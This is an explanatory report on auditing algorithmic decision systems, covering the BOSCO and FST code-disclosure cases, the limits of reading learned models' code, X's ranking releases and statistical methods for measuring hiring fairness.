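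The proof relies on an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Suppose somebody had a perfect discrimination detector. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new hiring program that works in two steps:

1. Run P on x and ignore the result.
2. Invite every man and reject every woman.

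If P finishes on x, the hiring program moves to its second step and discriminates. If P runs forever, the hiring program never answers anyone, so it treats men and women alike. Applying the perfect detector to the hiring program would therefore tell us whether P finishes on x. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input, so the perfect detector is impossible.

The theorem applies only to a single procedure that has to work for all programs. A tool can still give correct answers for many programs and "don't know" for the rest, and it is still possible to prove things about one particular program. The points system always finishes, because it has no steps that could repeat for ever, and its rules produce only 24 combinations. Reading it and finding no rule that uses sex is a proof about that particular program.

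Kroll and colleagues make a stronger claim than the theorem. They write that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. The points system is a counterexample, because nobody designed it with proofs in mind but it is short enough to verify. Their claim is still a sensible practical guide for a program with hundreds of thousands of lines.

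Designers can make a program easier to check by dividing it into modules that an auditor can examine separately. They can also add assertions, which state what should be true at a given point and stop the running program if it isn't. The most powerful method is to write a precise specification of what the program should do, along with a proof, which a computer can check before the program runs, that the code meets the specification for every possible input. Kroll and colleagues report that the aviation industry has used such techniques to ensure that guidance software does not crash. The choice of programming language can also exclude some errors. For example, programmers who use a "memory-safe" language such as Java can't make the mistake behind Heartbleed.

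The staffing agency could use a simple version of this idea by putting the scoring rules in a module that receives only years of experience, licence and longest break. An auditor could then read the few lines that pass information to the module and confirm that sex, title and school never reach the score. The module would still receive the career break, so the nine-point gap would remain.

Proofs also need an exact statement, and laws are often vague, sometimes deliberately. A programmer can prove that a program subtracts 15 points for every break longer than twelve months, but deciding whether the agency can justify the deduction under discrimination law takes argument and evidence about the job.

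### BOSCO: refused applicants and a seven-year request for code

The best-known legal fight over reading the code of a government's decision software concerns BOSCO, a rule-based program. Spain's ministry for the ecological transition created it to determine who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. Electricity companies use its results to process applications. The discount is small but matters to poor households. According to *Spain*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions, someone earning less than €470 a month would save €137 a year.

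The government tightened the eligibility rules and made everyone who already had the discount register again by the end of 2018. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the Free Software Foundation Europe, reports that the number of people getting the discount then fell from 2.4 million to close to 1.5 million, though an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public administration, also found low take-up, counting 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million potential ones in 2019.

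Low take-up does not prove that the software was wrong, because some people had never heard of the discount and others may have given up on the paperwork. But AlgorithmWatch also reports more than half a million rejected applications and attributes at least some of them to BOSCO.

The first sign of a software error came from refused applicants. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) describes dozens of calls from people whom BOSCO had wrongly turned down. FSFE recounts the complaint of a retired widow whose pension status entitled her to the discount even if her income was above the usual limit, but whom BOSCO rejected automatically. A program that applied the income limit without the exception would produce this result, but so would a correct program using a mistaken pension record. A single complaint can therefore start an investigation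 but is rarely enough to identify the cause.

Civio also had its own version of the rules, in a simplified app it had built with Spain's markets and competition commission to guide people through the application. Civio says the app helped more than 300,000 people. A second program that applies the same law is very useful to an auditor, because when the two disagree about an applicant, at least one is wrong, and the auditor knows which case to check against the law. The programs can still agree and both be wrong if they were built on the same misreading of the law.

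In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for four things, which El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, a commentary in a Spanish legal publication, lists:

- the program's technical specifications
- the results of tests of whether the program met them
- the source code
- any other document that would show how the program worked.

The ministry did not answer. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council, which handles freedom of information complaints, told the ministry to release the specifications and test results. It let the ministry withhold the code as intellectual property but rejected the ministry's arguments about national and public security.

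Civio found from the documents alone that BOSCO was turning down eligible people, and worked with the authorities to reduce the problem. Civio's page on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, includes the ministry's functional analysis, which describes what the program is supposed to do, and its use cases, which describe how the program should handle particular situations.

An auditor can compare such documents with the law without reading any code. This works well when the designers misunderstood the law, because the mistake will appear in the documents. It fails when the documents are right but a programmer departed from them, for instance by typing "less than" where the rule is "no more than". The documents also tend to leave out routine details such as the handling of missing records, which was the faulty part of the heating subsidy program.

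Civio went to court for the code and lost twice, in December 2021 and April 2024. The government relied on two technical assessments. In one, a senior IT official at the ministry argued that someone with the code could mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or obtain applicants' personal data. In the other, an expert from the National Cryptologic Centre claimed that opening any system's source code would make that system vulnerable. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) reports that the government's evidence also raised the possibility of access to the tax agency's data.

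The Supreme Court overturned these decisions in September 2025. According to Civio, it held that the lower courts had accepted the government's assertions without weighing them against the public interest. The court reasoned that if opening code always counted as a security breach, nobody could obtain a government program. It also accepted that BOSCO's rules are separate from applicants' data, so releasing the code would not release their records. It gave less weight to the government's intellectual property claim because the government owned the program and did not sell it. The court added that outside scrutiny can help find and fix security flaws.

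The judges also considered that BOSCO decides automatically, without giving reasons, and that an error in it has a "multiplier effect", denying help to thousands of people where a clerk's mistake would affect one. This is a strong argument for reading the code of rule-based software in particular, because one wrong line affects everyone who meets its condition. The court also noted that no independent authority supervised such programs. The argument for giving the code to an outside group is somewhat weaker where a regulator can inspect it in confidence.

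Civio won the case but was still waiting for BOSCO's code at the end of 2025, according to its report on that year. It made enforcing the ruling an aim for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a project in which Civio is recording which public bodies resist the ruling and preparing new requests, but does not mention that BOSCO's code has been delivered or report any findings from it.

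Other authorities still refuse similar requests. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government of Galicia and its transparency commission refused to release the model behind an AI system that matches unemployed people with jobs. They argued that they would lose their return on investment if the model were published, and cited unspecified security problems of the kind the Supreme Court had dismissed.

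No public account describes what BOSCO's code contains. Complaints and functional documents exposed the errors known so far, so the case does not prove that code review catches errors, though it is sometimes treated as proof. The code may contain other errors that nobody could have found in the documents.

### FST: an undisclosed step in DNA software

In New York, an expert did get to read the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which the city's medical examiner's office had developed to interpret DNA samples containing material from several people. FST calculated a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if an unknown person did instead. A ratio of 1,000 is strong evidence against the suspect, while a ratio below 1 favours the suspect.

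The office began using FST in 2011, and for five years defence lawyers could not get the code examined, even under a confidentiality order. In 2016 a federal judge allowed a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, to review it. Adams found a function that the office had not disclosed. DNA analysis compares variants at several locations in the genome, and under certain conditions the function removed a location from the calculation. The evidence it discarded could have helped the defendant. The judge made the code public the following year, after a request from the news organisation ProPublica.

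Jeanna Matthews, Adams and colleagues later measured the effect in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019), using 439 samples from the office's own validation study, which was meant to show that FST was reliable. The hidden function removed data from 104 of them (23.7%) and tended to push the results towards wrongly including people whose DNA was not in the sample.

Random tests would miss the faulty rule in the heating subsidy program because it applied to so few people, whereas almost any batch of test samples would have triggered FST's hidden function many times. But a tester who sees a likelihood ratio of 40 has no independent way of knowing that it should have been 15, while anyone can look up whether a household with a given income qualifies for a subsidy. Adams had to read the code to learn that the function existed, and the researchers then had to run the program on real samples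 to find out how much it affected the results.

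## Why the code of a learned model does not show how it behaves

Nathaniel Adams could find FST's hidden function because a programmer had written it into the code. A learned model's decision rule comes from its training data, so the source code exposes "the machine learning method used and not the data-driven decision rule", as Kroll and colleagues put it.

### One program, two hiring histories

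Suppose the staffing agency tries out the simplest learned program possible. Its only input is whether the applicant has a career gap, and its score is the share of past applicants with the same answer whom recruiters hired:

```
for gap in ["yes", "no"]:
    score[gap] = hired_before(gap) / applied_before(gap)

if score[applicant.gap] >= 0.35:
    accept
else:
    reject
```

The first two lines train the model, and the rest apply it to a new applicant. Suppose that 40% of women and 10% of men have a career gap, and that the agency could run this code on either of two hiring histories.

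| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Past applicants with a gap whom recruiters hired | 40% | 20% |
| Past applicants without a gap whom recruiters hired | 40% | 50% |
| New applicant with a gap | Scores 0.40, accepted | Scores 0.20, rejected |
| New applicant without a gap | Scores 0.40, accepted | Scores 0.50, accepted |
| Women accepted | 100% | 60% |
| Men accepted | 100% | 90% |

When trained on history A, the program treats everyone alike. When trained on history B, it accepts only people without a gap, so the selection ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.90 = 0.67 and the fairness gap is 30 percentage points. The code is identical in both cases and contains no reference to sex.

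An auditor who reads this code can establish that sex is not an input, that the score is a past hiring rate and that the cutoff is 0.35. These facts are useful, but they are true of both versions. Even a more skilful auditor could not use the code to tell the versions apart, because it does not contain the hiring rates.

Small differences in the data can greatly change who passes. If recruiters had hired 36% of the people with gaps, all of today's applicants with gaps would pass, but if they had hired 34%, none would.

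The applicant's score also depends on how recruiters treated other people. The technology researcher danah boyd made a similar point about Facebook's News Feed in remarks to a European Parliament roundtable, which Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* reproduces. Personalised results come from comparing one user's data with everyone else's, so boyd argued that someone with Facebook's algorithm would "know nothing without the data". That is a little too strong, because the hiring code does rule out direct use of sex, and code that prepares training data can contain the same mistakes as any other program.

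### Training data

An auditor who has the old applications can run the one-input program's code on them and get the exact rule. This is harder with a neural network, but the auditor can still learn a lot from the data.

The auditor might start by counting how many people of each kind the data covers. If only 25 past applicants had a career gap and recruiters hired 5 of them, the score for a gap is 0.20. Four more hires would have raised it to 0.36, enough to pass, so the agency would be rejecting every future applicant with a gap because of four past decisions. The data may also leave out the people who matter most. If the agency wanted to predict job performance instead of recruiters' decisions, it would have performance records only for the people it had hired.

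Training data can also expose proxies if the files still record applicants' sex. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and 40% of the women and 10% of the men have career gaps, then 80% of the applicants with gaps are women. But a strong correlation does not prove that the model uses the proxy. In history A, career gaps are just as closely related to sex, but they make no difference to the decision.

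Developers usually hold back some of the old data to test the finished model. This test is a poor check for bias because the same recruiters decided on the held-back applications. In history B, they would also have hired about 20% of the held-back applicants with gaps, so the model's prediction would look accurate. Casper and colleagues warn that testing data can reinforce biases in a dataset.

Auditors who can obtain either the training data or the code of a learned system should generally choose the data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave much more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

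### Labels and the training objective

The label is the answer that training treats as correct for each example. Because the agency's labels are recruiters' decisions, its network learns to predict whom recruiters would choose, not necessarily who would do the job well. The objective is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes, usually a measure of error. If the objective counts every error equally and only 2% of past applicants were over 60, the network can be wrong about all of them and still be 98% accurate.

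Both choices are normally visible in the code or documentation, but their consequences are not. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the standard example, a commercial program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The program did not use race as an input. Its label was how much each patient's healthcare would cost, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most.

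The researchers compared the program's scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. The hospital automatically considered patients above a certain score for the programme. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

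In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the same patients and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The original developer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias they had measured by 84%.

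A code reviewer could have seen that the program predicted cost and asked whether cost was a good measure of need. The researchers needed the scores and a separate measure of patients' health to find out how much harm that choice did, but they did not have to read the model's weights.

### Settings, logs and weights

Training settings, such as the size of the network, how long to train it and how to treat incomplete records, can change who gets accepted. For example, the agency might set the training program to ignore any application without employment dates, which could remove many people with irregular careers from the training data. The auditor can see this setting in a file but has to retrain the network without it to measure its effect.

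Unless the agency recorded its random starting values and software versions, an auditor who retrains the network will get one that is similar to the agency's but not identical. Training usually starts from random weights, and two networks trained on the same data can be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular applicants. Retraining can therefore show that the dates setting tends to hurt people with gaps, but it may not explain why one person was rejected.

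Logs are the records that the training program and its users keep, such as the version of the data used, how the error fell during training and each finished model's test scores. They can show that the agency trained ten networks and chose the most accurate, even though another was nearly as accurate and had a much smaller fairness gap. But logs don't contain results for tests the agency never ran, and an overall accuracy figure may hide poor results for a small group.

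The code and the weights together define the full rule. For the one-input program after history B, the weights file would contain two numbers, 0.20 and 0.50, and anyone with the code and the file could state exactly what the program does. A neural network's weights define its behavior just as exactly, but there may be millions of them, and usually no single weight represents the penalty on career gaps.

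An auditor can still use a weights file without understanding it. With the code for running the network, the auditor can test as many invented CVs as needed on a separate computer, where the agency can't see the tests. The auditor can also record the network's activations. The auditor needs the right settings as well as the code. If the agency trained the network on gaps measured in months and the auditor enters them in years, the network will process a two-year gap as a two-month gap.

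Even a complete set of weights does not show an auditor where a rule came from. The score would be 0.20 whether recruiters disliked career gaps or the applicants with gaps happened to lack forklift licences.

### Rotterdam: code, model and data together

Outside auditors rarely get all these materials, but the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports got nearly all of them for a learned model in Rotterdam. The Dutch city used the model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for possible fraud or mistakes. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code, the trained model file and the training data, and published its findings in *Suspicion Machines* (2023) with WIRED and other partners.

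The model took 315 inputs, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' opinions of the person. It combined 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. A person can read any one tree, but the score depends on all 500, and being a woman might raise it on one path through a tree and lower it on another.

The reporters therefore ran the model, changing one characteristic at a time and comparing the scores. They found that women, parents and people who struggled with Dutch tended to score higher than otherwise similar people. Because the reporters had the file, they could do this without the city's cooperation or affecting any real case.

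The code and data helped to explain the scores. For some inputs, the city's software had reduced caseworkers' written remarks to a yes or no for whether a remark existed, so a kind remark counted the same as a damning one. An outsider testing the model would receive only the yes or no, so only someone who can see how the software prepares its inputs is likely to notice this.

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. It recorded which of them had broken a rule, according to the investigators, but not how common violations were among everyone else. If investigators had examined some groups more closely, the labels would reflect that, and the model file could not correct for it.

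### What X's code releases revealed

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The code chooses posts for the "For You" feed, which users see by default. The company first published it in March 2023 and substantially updated it in July 2023 and September 2025. In January 2026 it separately published a rewritten version, which it expanded in May and August.

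All these versions share a basic design. A trained model predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by an engagement weight, a number that X chooses to reflect how much it values that reaction, and adds up the results:

score = sum of (engagement weight × predicted probability)

The 2023 code did not include the engagement weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute article explains that Twitter kept them separately because it adjusted them often, and had to publish them in addition to the code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 values as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. In August 2026, X published values that reduced the weight of a reply to 5.0.

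That change alone can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose the model gives a holiday photo a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives a political argument a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. With the 2023 weights, the argument comes first:

photo: 0.5 × 0.30 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.285

argument: 0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.430

With a reply weight of 5.0 and the same weight for likes, the photo scores 0.200 and the argument 0.175. The code that multiplies and adds is the same each time.

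Someone with only the September 2025 release could not have done this calculation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 30 engagement weights in that release, all with a default value of 0.0. If X had used those values, every post would have had the same score. The real values were in settings that X had not released.

Bekavac and Mayer started from the code that assembles the feed and worked backwards through a repository of about 615,000 lines. They found 13 places where code in use depended on something missing from the release, including the ranking models, the instructions given to X's language model Grok and the list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into the feed. They also checked whether the current feed could reach each piece of code. Without this check, they would have reported 36 more missing settings that belonged to code left over from 2023.

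#### How the advantage for paying users moved into the model

The 2023 code multiplied the score of a paying "Blue" subscriber's post by 4 for users who followed the subscriber and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone could read those numbers, but doubling a post's score does not double its audience, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute article.

Bekavac and Mayer report that by September 2025 these multipliers had been removed or were in code that no longer ran. Instead, the ranking model took the author's Blue status as an input. The model might have learned to favour subscribers strongly, slightly or not at all, or even to rank them lower. To find out, an auditor would need access to the model to score matching posts with Blue status switched on and off. Ranking software can therefore become harder to audit even if the company publishes just as much code.

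Names in the code can also mislead. In 2023, many readers focused on a label called "author_is_republican", but Fortune (2023) reported that the published code did not indicate how the company used it. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, nevertheless said in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) that earlier versions had directly revealed measurements favouring Republican posts, though a label's name is weak evidence for that claim.

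The 2025 release contained a similar label for a post's political leaning, with a programmer's comment that it did not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer traced the label through the code and found that no filter, score adjustment or model input used it. The code could record how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user saw, but this was off by default. Their work supports the comment for the released code, but they could not tell whether unreleased parts of X's system used the records.

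#### The 2026 releases

X (2026) says in the README, or introductory file, to its new code that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Instead, a model based on Grok learns from each user's past likes, replies and other actions. Wiedemann argues that any political bias is now in the trained model, so the company's programmers don't have to write it into the code. This is plausible, but the January release could neither confirm nor refute his further claim that the feed favours right-wing content. Behavioural audits of the platform are better suited to testing that claim.

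The January release omitted the trained model, its training data and the engagement weights, which X withheld "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, told Engadget that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected that such releases create a pretence of transparency because people may think they can use them to audit the system.

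X has since answered part of this criticism. In May 2026 it added a trained "mini" version of the ranking model, a file of about 3 GB that lets outsiders run the whole process. They can use it to check that the code works, but this smaller model may rank posts differently from the one that serves X's users.

The August release added the engagement weights and more of the filtering code, according to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said outsiders could run the ranker themselves. X also began letting active users download the labels it had applied to their accounts and posts. The report does not mention any release of training data. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk announced two further changes to the algorithm in October, so an auditor can't assume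 that the values released in August still apply.

Some researchers have built their own models to replace the missing ones. Li and Gao reconstructed the 2023 ranking system, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 American election and simulated how posts from low-credibility sources would spread. In their data, replies made up 33% of the engagement with such posts, compared with 46% for posts from high-credibility sources with the same total engagement. The system adds up the different kinds of engagement, so many likes can compensate for few replies.

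Changing the engagement weights did little to reduce the advantage that adding up predicted engagement gave low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. Holding back posts predicted to draw too few replies and quotes reduced the advantage. This is a good use of published code, because the adding-up is a design choice that anyone can read there. But the predictions came from Li and Gao's own model, so their results cannot show how much misinformation X's system spread.

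### Kroll's reply: design choices remain reviewable

Joshua Kroll, who was first author on *Accountable Algorithms*, thinks people give up on learned systems too easily. In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), he argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody built it for a purpose, made assumptions and decided that it was fit for use. Overseers can examine those choices, along with the system's inputs, outputs and effects, even if nobody can follow the learned rule itself. Kroll would call it malpractice for an operator to use a system without good evidence that it works, and he would not accept the system's complexity as an excuse.

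A footnote in his earlier article with colleagues makes the related point that an operator who chooses a system nobody can interpret, when an interpretable one is available, has made a design decision and can be asked to justify it.

An auditor could put this into practice at the staffing agency by asking for the records behind its network:

- why the agency chose recruiters' past decisions as the label, and whether it considered job performance instead
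- what it assumed about career gaps, and whether it had evidence
- which groups it tested the network on, what it found and what it changed as a result
- who approved the network, and for which jobs.

The case that Obermeyer and colleagues studied supports Kroll, because anyone who knew that the developer had chosen cost as the label could have questioned that choice without understanding the model. X's releases also support his view that opacity often comes from the people in charge and not from the technology. X kept its engagement weights secret in January 2026 and published them in August, though nothing about machine learning had prevented it from publishing them earlier.

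Narayanan argues that Twitter could not publish its trained models or their data without violating users' privacy. That is a good reason not to publish them, but an auditor could still inspect them in confidence.

The more serious difficulty is that a review of design choices depends on the developer's own records, which may be incomplete or flattering. A choice that looks sensible can also have bad effects that nobody anticipated. Predicting cost probably looked reasonable to the people who built the healthcare program, and the size of the problem became clear only when researchers compared its scores with patients' health. Kroll's approach allows for this, since he wants overseers to examine outcomes as well as designs. Missing records can also be informative. If the agency has no record of comparing the network's results for men and women, the auditor can report that failure without opening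 the weights file.

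## Testing fairness with inputs and outputs

If the staffing agency never compared its network's results for men and women, an auditor can do so with a list of decisions and each person's group. The arithmetic is simple, but an auditor who does it correctly can still reach the wrong conclusion by counting the wrong thing or too few people.

### Choosing the measure and the population

In *Auditing as policy*, a note for the OECD's competition committee, O'Neill (2023) suggests starting with a list of possible harms. Each item names a group and an outcome, and it would be a problem if the group did worse on that outcome. The auditor then turns each item into a measurement. O'Neill's example is a hiring algorithm that scores candidates from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers. To look for gender bias, an auditor could compare women's and men's average scores, their shares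 in each tier, or the shares that managers interview.

These measurements can give different results. Suppose 30% of the women who apply to the staffing agency score 49, the matching 30% of men score 51, and everyone else's scores are the same for both sexes. The average scores differ by only 0.6 points, but the pass mark is 50, so the interview rates differ by 30 percentage points. Applicants care about interviews, so the interview rate is the better measurement here.

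Some measures also require knowing who deserved a favourable decision. Equal opportunity, as fairness researchers use the term, compares success rates only among people who deserved one, such as applicants who could do the job.

The auditor must also choose which population to test, for example everyone who applied for a warehouse supervisor job in 2026. If the agency advertised those jobs mainly to men, a test of applicants will miss the women who never heard about the jobs.

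O'Neill would also decide in advance how often to repeat the audit, what result is acceptable and what happens if the system fails. Otherwise the operator can look at the result and then argue for a threshold that the system passes.

### Where the decisions come from

An auditor can collect decisions that the system has already made about real people, or submit inputs and record the outputs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) compares several ways of doing this for social media platforms. Most of these methods also work for job sites.

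| Source | What the auditor learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's past decisions | How real applicants fared | The operator may supply incomplete records |
| Paired tests | Whether changing one attribute changes the answer | Real men and women differ in more than one attribute |
| Programming interface (API) | Answers to many queries, quickly | A public API may not provide the data the auditor needs |
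| Automated accounts | What a user with a given profile sees | The accounts only imitate users |
| Scraping (copying web pages by program) | What the site displays | A small change of layout can break the program |
| Volunteers' data | What real users see | Volunteers may be unlike other users |

Scraping can show a pattern without showing its cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions a study in which researchers scraped a jobs platform to check whether workers' gender correlated with their ranking. If women rank lower, the platform may be using gender or something correlated with it, such as hours worked.

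Automated accounts, also called sock puppets, let an auditor run an experiment. The auditor could create 50 male and 50 female profiles, make them browse the same pages and record which job advertisements each one receives. But these accounts lack the years of history that real users have, and an operator that recognises them may treat them differently.

Collecting data from volunteers makes an audit realistic because it records what actual users see. The Citizen Browser project, for instance, automatically collected the Facebook feeds of real users. The Ada Lovelace Institute cautioned that researchers had so far demonstrated such collection only on desktop computers, so it could miss what people see on their phones.

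For the staffing agency, it makes sense to start with past decisions because they include real applicants' career breaks. Paired tests can then show whether the system responds to sex itself.

### A worked example

Suppose the auditor draws 400 men and 400 women at random from the agency's applicants. The agency called 120 of the men (30%) and 92 of the women (23%) to interview. The fairness gap is seven percentage points, and the selection ratio is 0.23 ÷ 0.30 = 0.77.

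A different random sample would have given a slightly different gap. The standard error estimates how much the gap tends to vary from sample to sample:

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400 + 0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0311

95% interval = 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.0311 ≈ 0.009 to 0.131

The interval runs from 0.9 to 13.1 points. If the auditor repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the measured gap, but the true gap could be very small or almost twice as large as measured.

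If these 800 people were the only applicants, the historical result would have no sampling error, and the agency would have called women at a rate exactly seven percentage points lower than men. The interval would still matter for predicting how the system will treat similar applicants next year.

With only 100 people per group and the same rates, the interval would run from about −5.2 to 19.2 points. It includes zero, so the auditor couldn't rule out that men and women have the same chance. That result would not show that the system is fair. An operator who wants a report that finds no unfairness therefore has a reason to prefer a small test.

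To measure the gap to within one point either way, the auditor needs

(1.96 ÷ 0.01)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.23 × 0.77) ≈ 14,900 people per group.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. The auditor should also ask how likely the test is to detect a gap that matters. If the true gap is seven points, about four in ten audits with 400 people per group will produce an interval that includes zero, compared with about two in ten audits with 620 per group.

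The auditor should set the sample size before starting. If the auditor instead calculates the interval after each fifth of the sample and stops as soon as it excludes zero, a system with no gap would fail about 14% of the time instead of 5%. This is because each check is another chance for random variation to look like a gap.

#### The same numbers from matched pairs

Now suppose the auditor submits 400 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and gets these results:

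| | Woman called | Woman not called |
|---|---|---|
| Man called | 60 | 60 |
| Man not called | 32 | 248 |

The system again calls 120 men and 92 women, so the gap is still seven points. But the 308 pairs in which both got the same answer contribute nothing to it. The gap comes only from the 60 pairs in which the system called just the man and the 32 in which it called just the woman:

gap = (60 − 32) ÷ 400 = 0.07

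standard error = √(60 + 32 − 28² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.0237

The 95% interval narrows to about 2.4 to 11.6 points because both members of each pair have equally strong CVs, so differences in CV strength largely cancel out.

The two CVs in each pair are otherwise identical, so this gap is also evidence that the system responds to sex or to whatever the auditor used to signal it, such as a first name.

An audit report should give both 60 and 32, since the average can hide unequal treatment. If both numbers were 46, the gap would be zero even though changing the applicant's sex had changed the answer in 92 pairs. Some systems also vary their answers at random, which the auditor can measure by submitting some CVs twice unchanged.

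### The four-fifths rule

American employers have long used the four-fifths rule as a threshold for the selection ratio. A selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the procedure disadvantages a group. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

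The agency's ratio of 0.77 fails, but it would have been exactly 0.80 if the agency had called four more women. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.61 to 0.97, so 800 applicants are too few to tell whether the system's true ratio is above or below the threshold. The rule doesn't account for this uncertainty unless the auditor adds a statistical test.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a system accepts 98% of men and 96% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.98, which is above the threshold, but the system rejects women twice as often as men. A gap can still be harmful when the system passes. With 100,000 applicants in each group, acceptance rates of 50% for men and 41% for women give a passing ratio of 0.82, but the system accepts 9,000 fewer women than men.

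The rule's official status is now in doubt. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Effective 31 July, the government removed references to the Guidelines from its own personnel regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, proposed rescinding the Guidelines and projected in its agenda that a final rule would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

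The statute itself has not changed. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that Congress wrote liability for disparate impact (unequal effects, with no need to prove intent) into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Applicants can still sue, and their lawyers will still use statistics. Auditors can keep reporting the ratio, but they should not present 0.80 as the line between legal and illegal.

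### Getting an answer from fewer queries

Testing 14,900 people per group is easy if the agency provides a spreadsheet. It is expensive if the auditor has to pay for each query to a language model, and difficult if the operator limits the number of queries. Two methods published in 2026 are designed to reduce the number of queries needed.

#### BAFA: choosing the most informative queries

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, tested a method called BAFA, short for Bounded Active Fairness Auditor. It works on systems that return a score, and it measures how well those scores separate good cases from bad ones in each group. For the staffing agency, one would pick a qualified woman and an unqualified woman at random and ask how often the qualified one scores higher. This probability is called the AUC, and is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. BAFA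 estimates the difference between the two groups' AUCs in three steps:

1. Query the system on a small starting sample that covers both groups.
2. Train two small stand-in models that both roughly reproduce the answers so far. One makes the difference between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible, so the true difference should lie between them.
3. Query the system on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, then retrain them. Stop when the two estimates are close enough.

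The researchers compared this with stratified sampling, which draws at random from each group. They ran each method 20 times on two systems. One was a hate-speech classifier in which they had planted a strong bias. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies.

| System | True difference in AUC | Allowed error | BAFA queries | Stratified queries |
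|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | About 0.14 | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | About 0.14 | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a system with an unusually severe bias. On GPT-4.1-mini, the saving was about fivefold for the strict target and small for the loose one. The loose target is not much use there, because its allowed error of 0.05 is larger than the difference the auditor is looking for. BAFA's estimates were worse than ordinary sampling's for the first 100 to 120 queries, probably because the stand-ins were so unlike the model they imitated.

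The researchers could calculate the query counts in the table because they knew the true difference and could see when the average error fell below the target. An auditor won't know the true difference and can only go by the distance between the two stand-ins' estimates. The true value lay between those estimates more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the range as a guarantee when the stand-ins and the audited model have different designs.

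BAFA reduces the number of queries, but the auditor still needs a large pool of texts (about 50,000 in each experiment), each labeled with the correct answer and the person's group. The auditor also needs enough computing power to keep retraining the stand-ins. BAFA deliberately selects unusual texts, so the auditor can't simply calculate an ordinary fairness gap from them.

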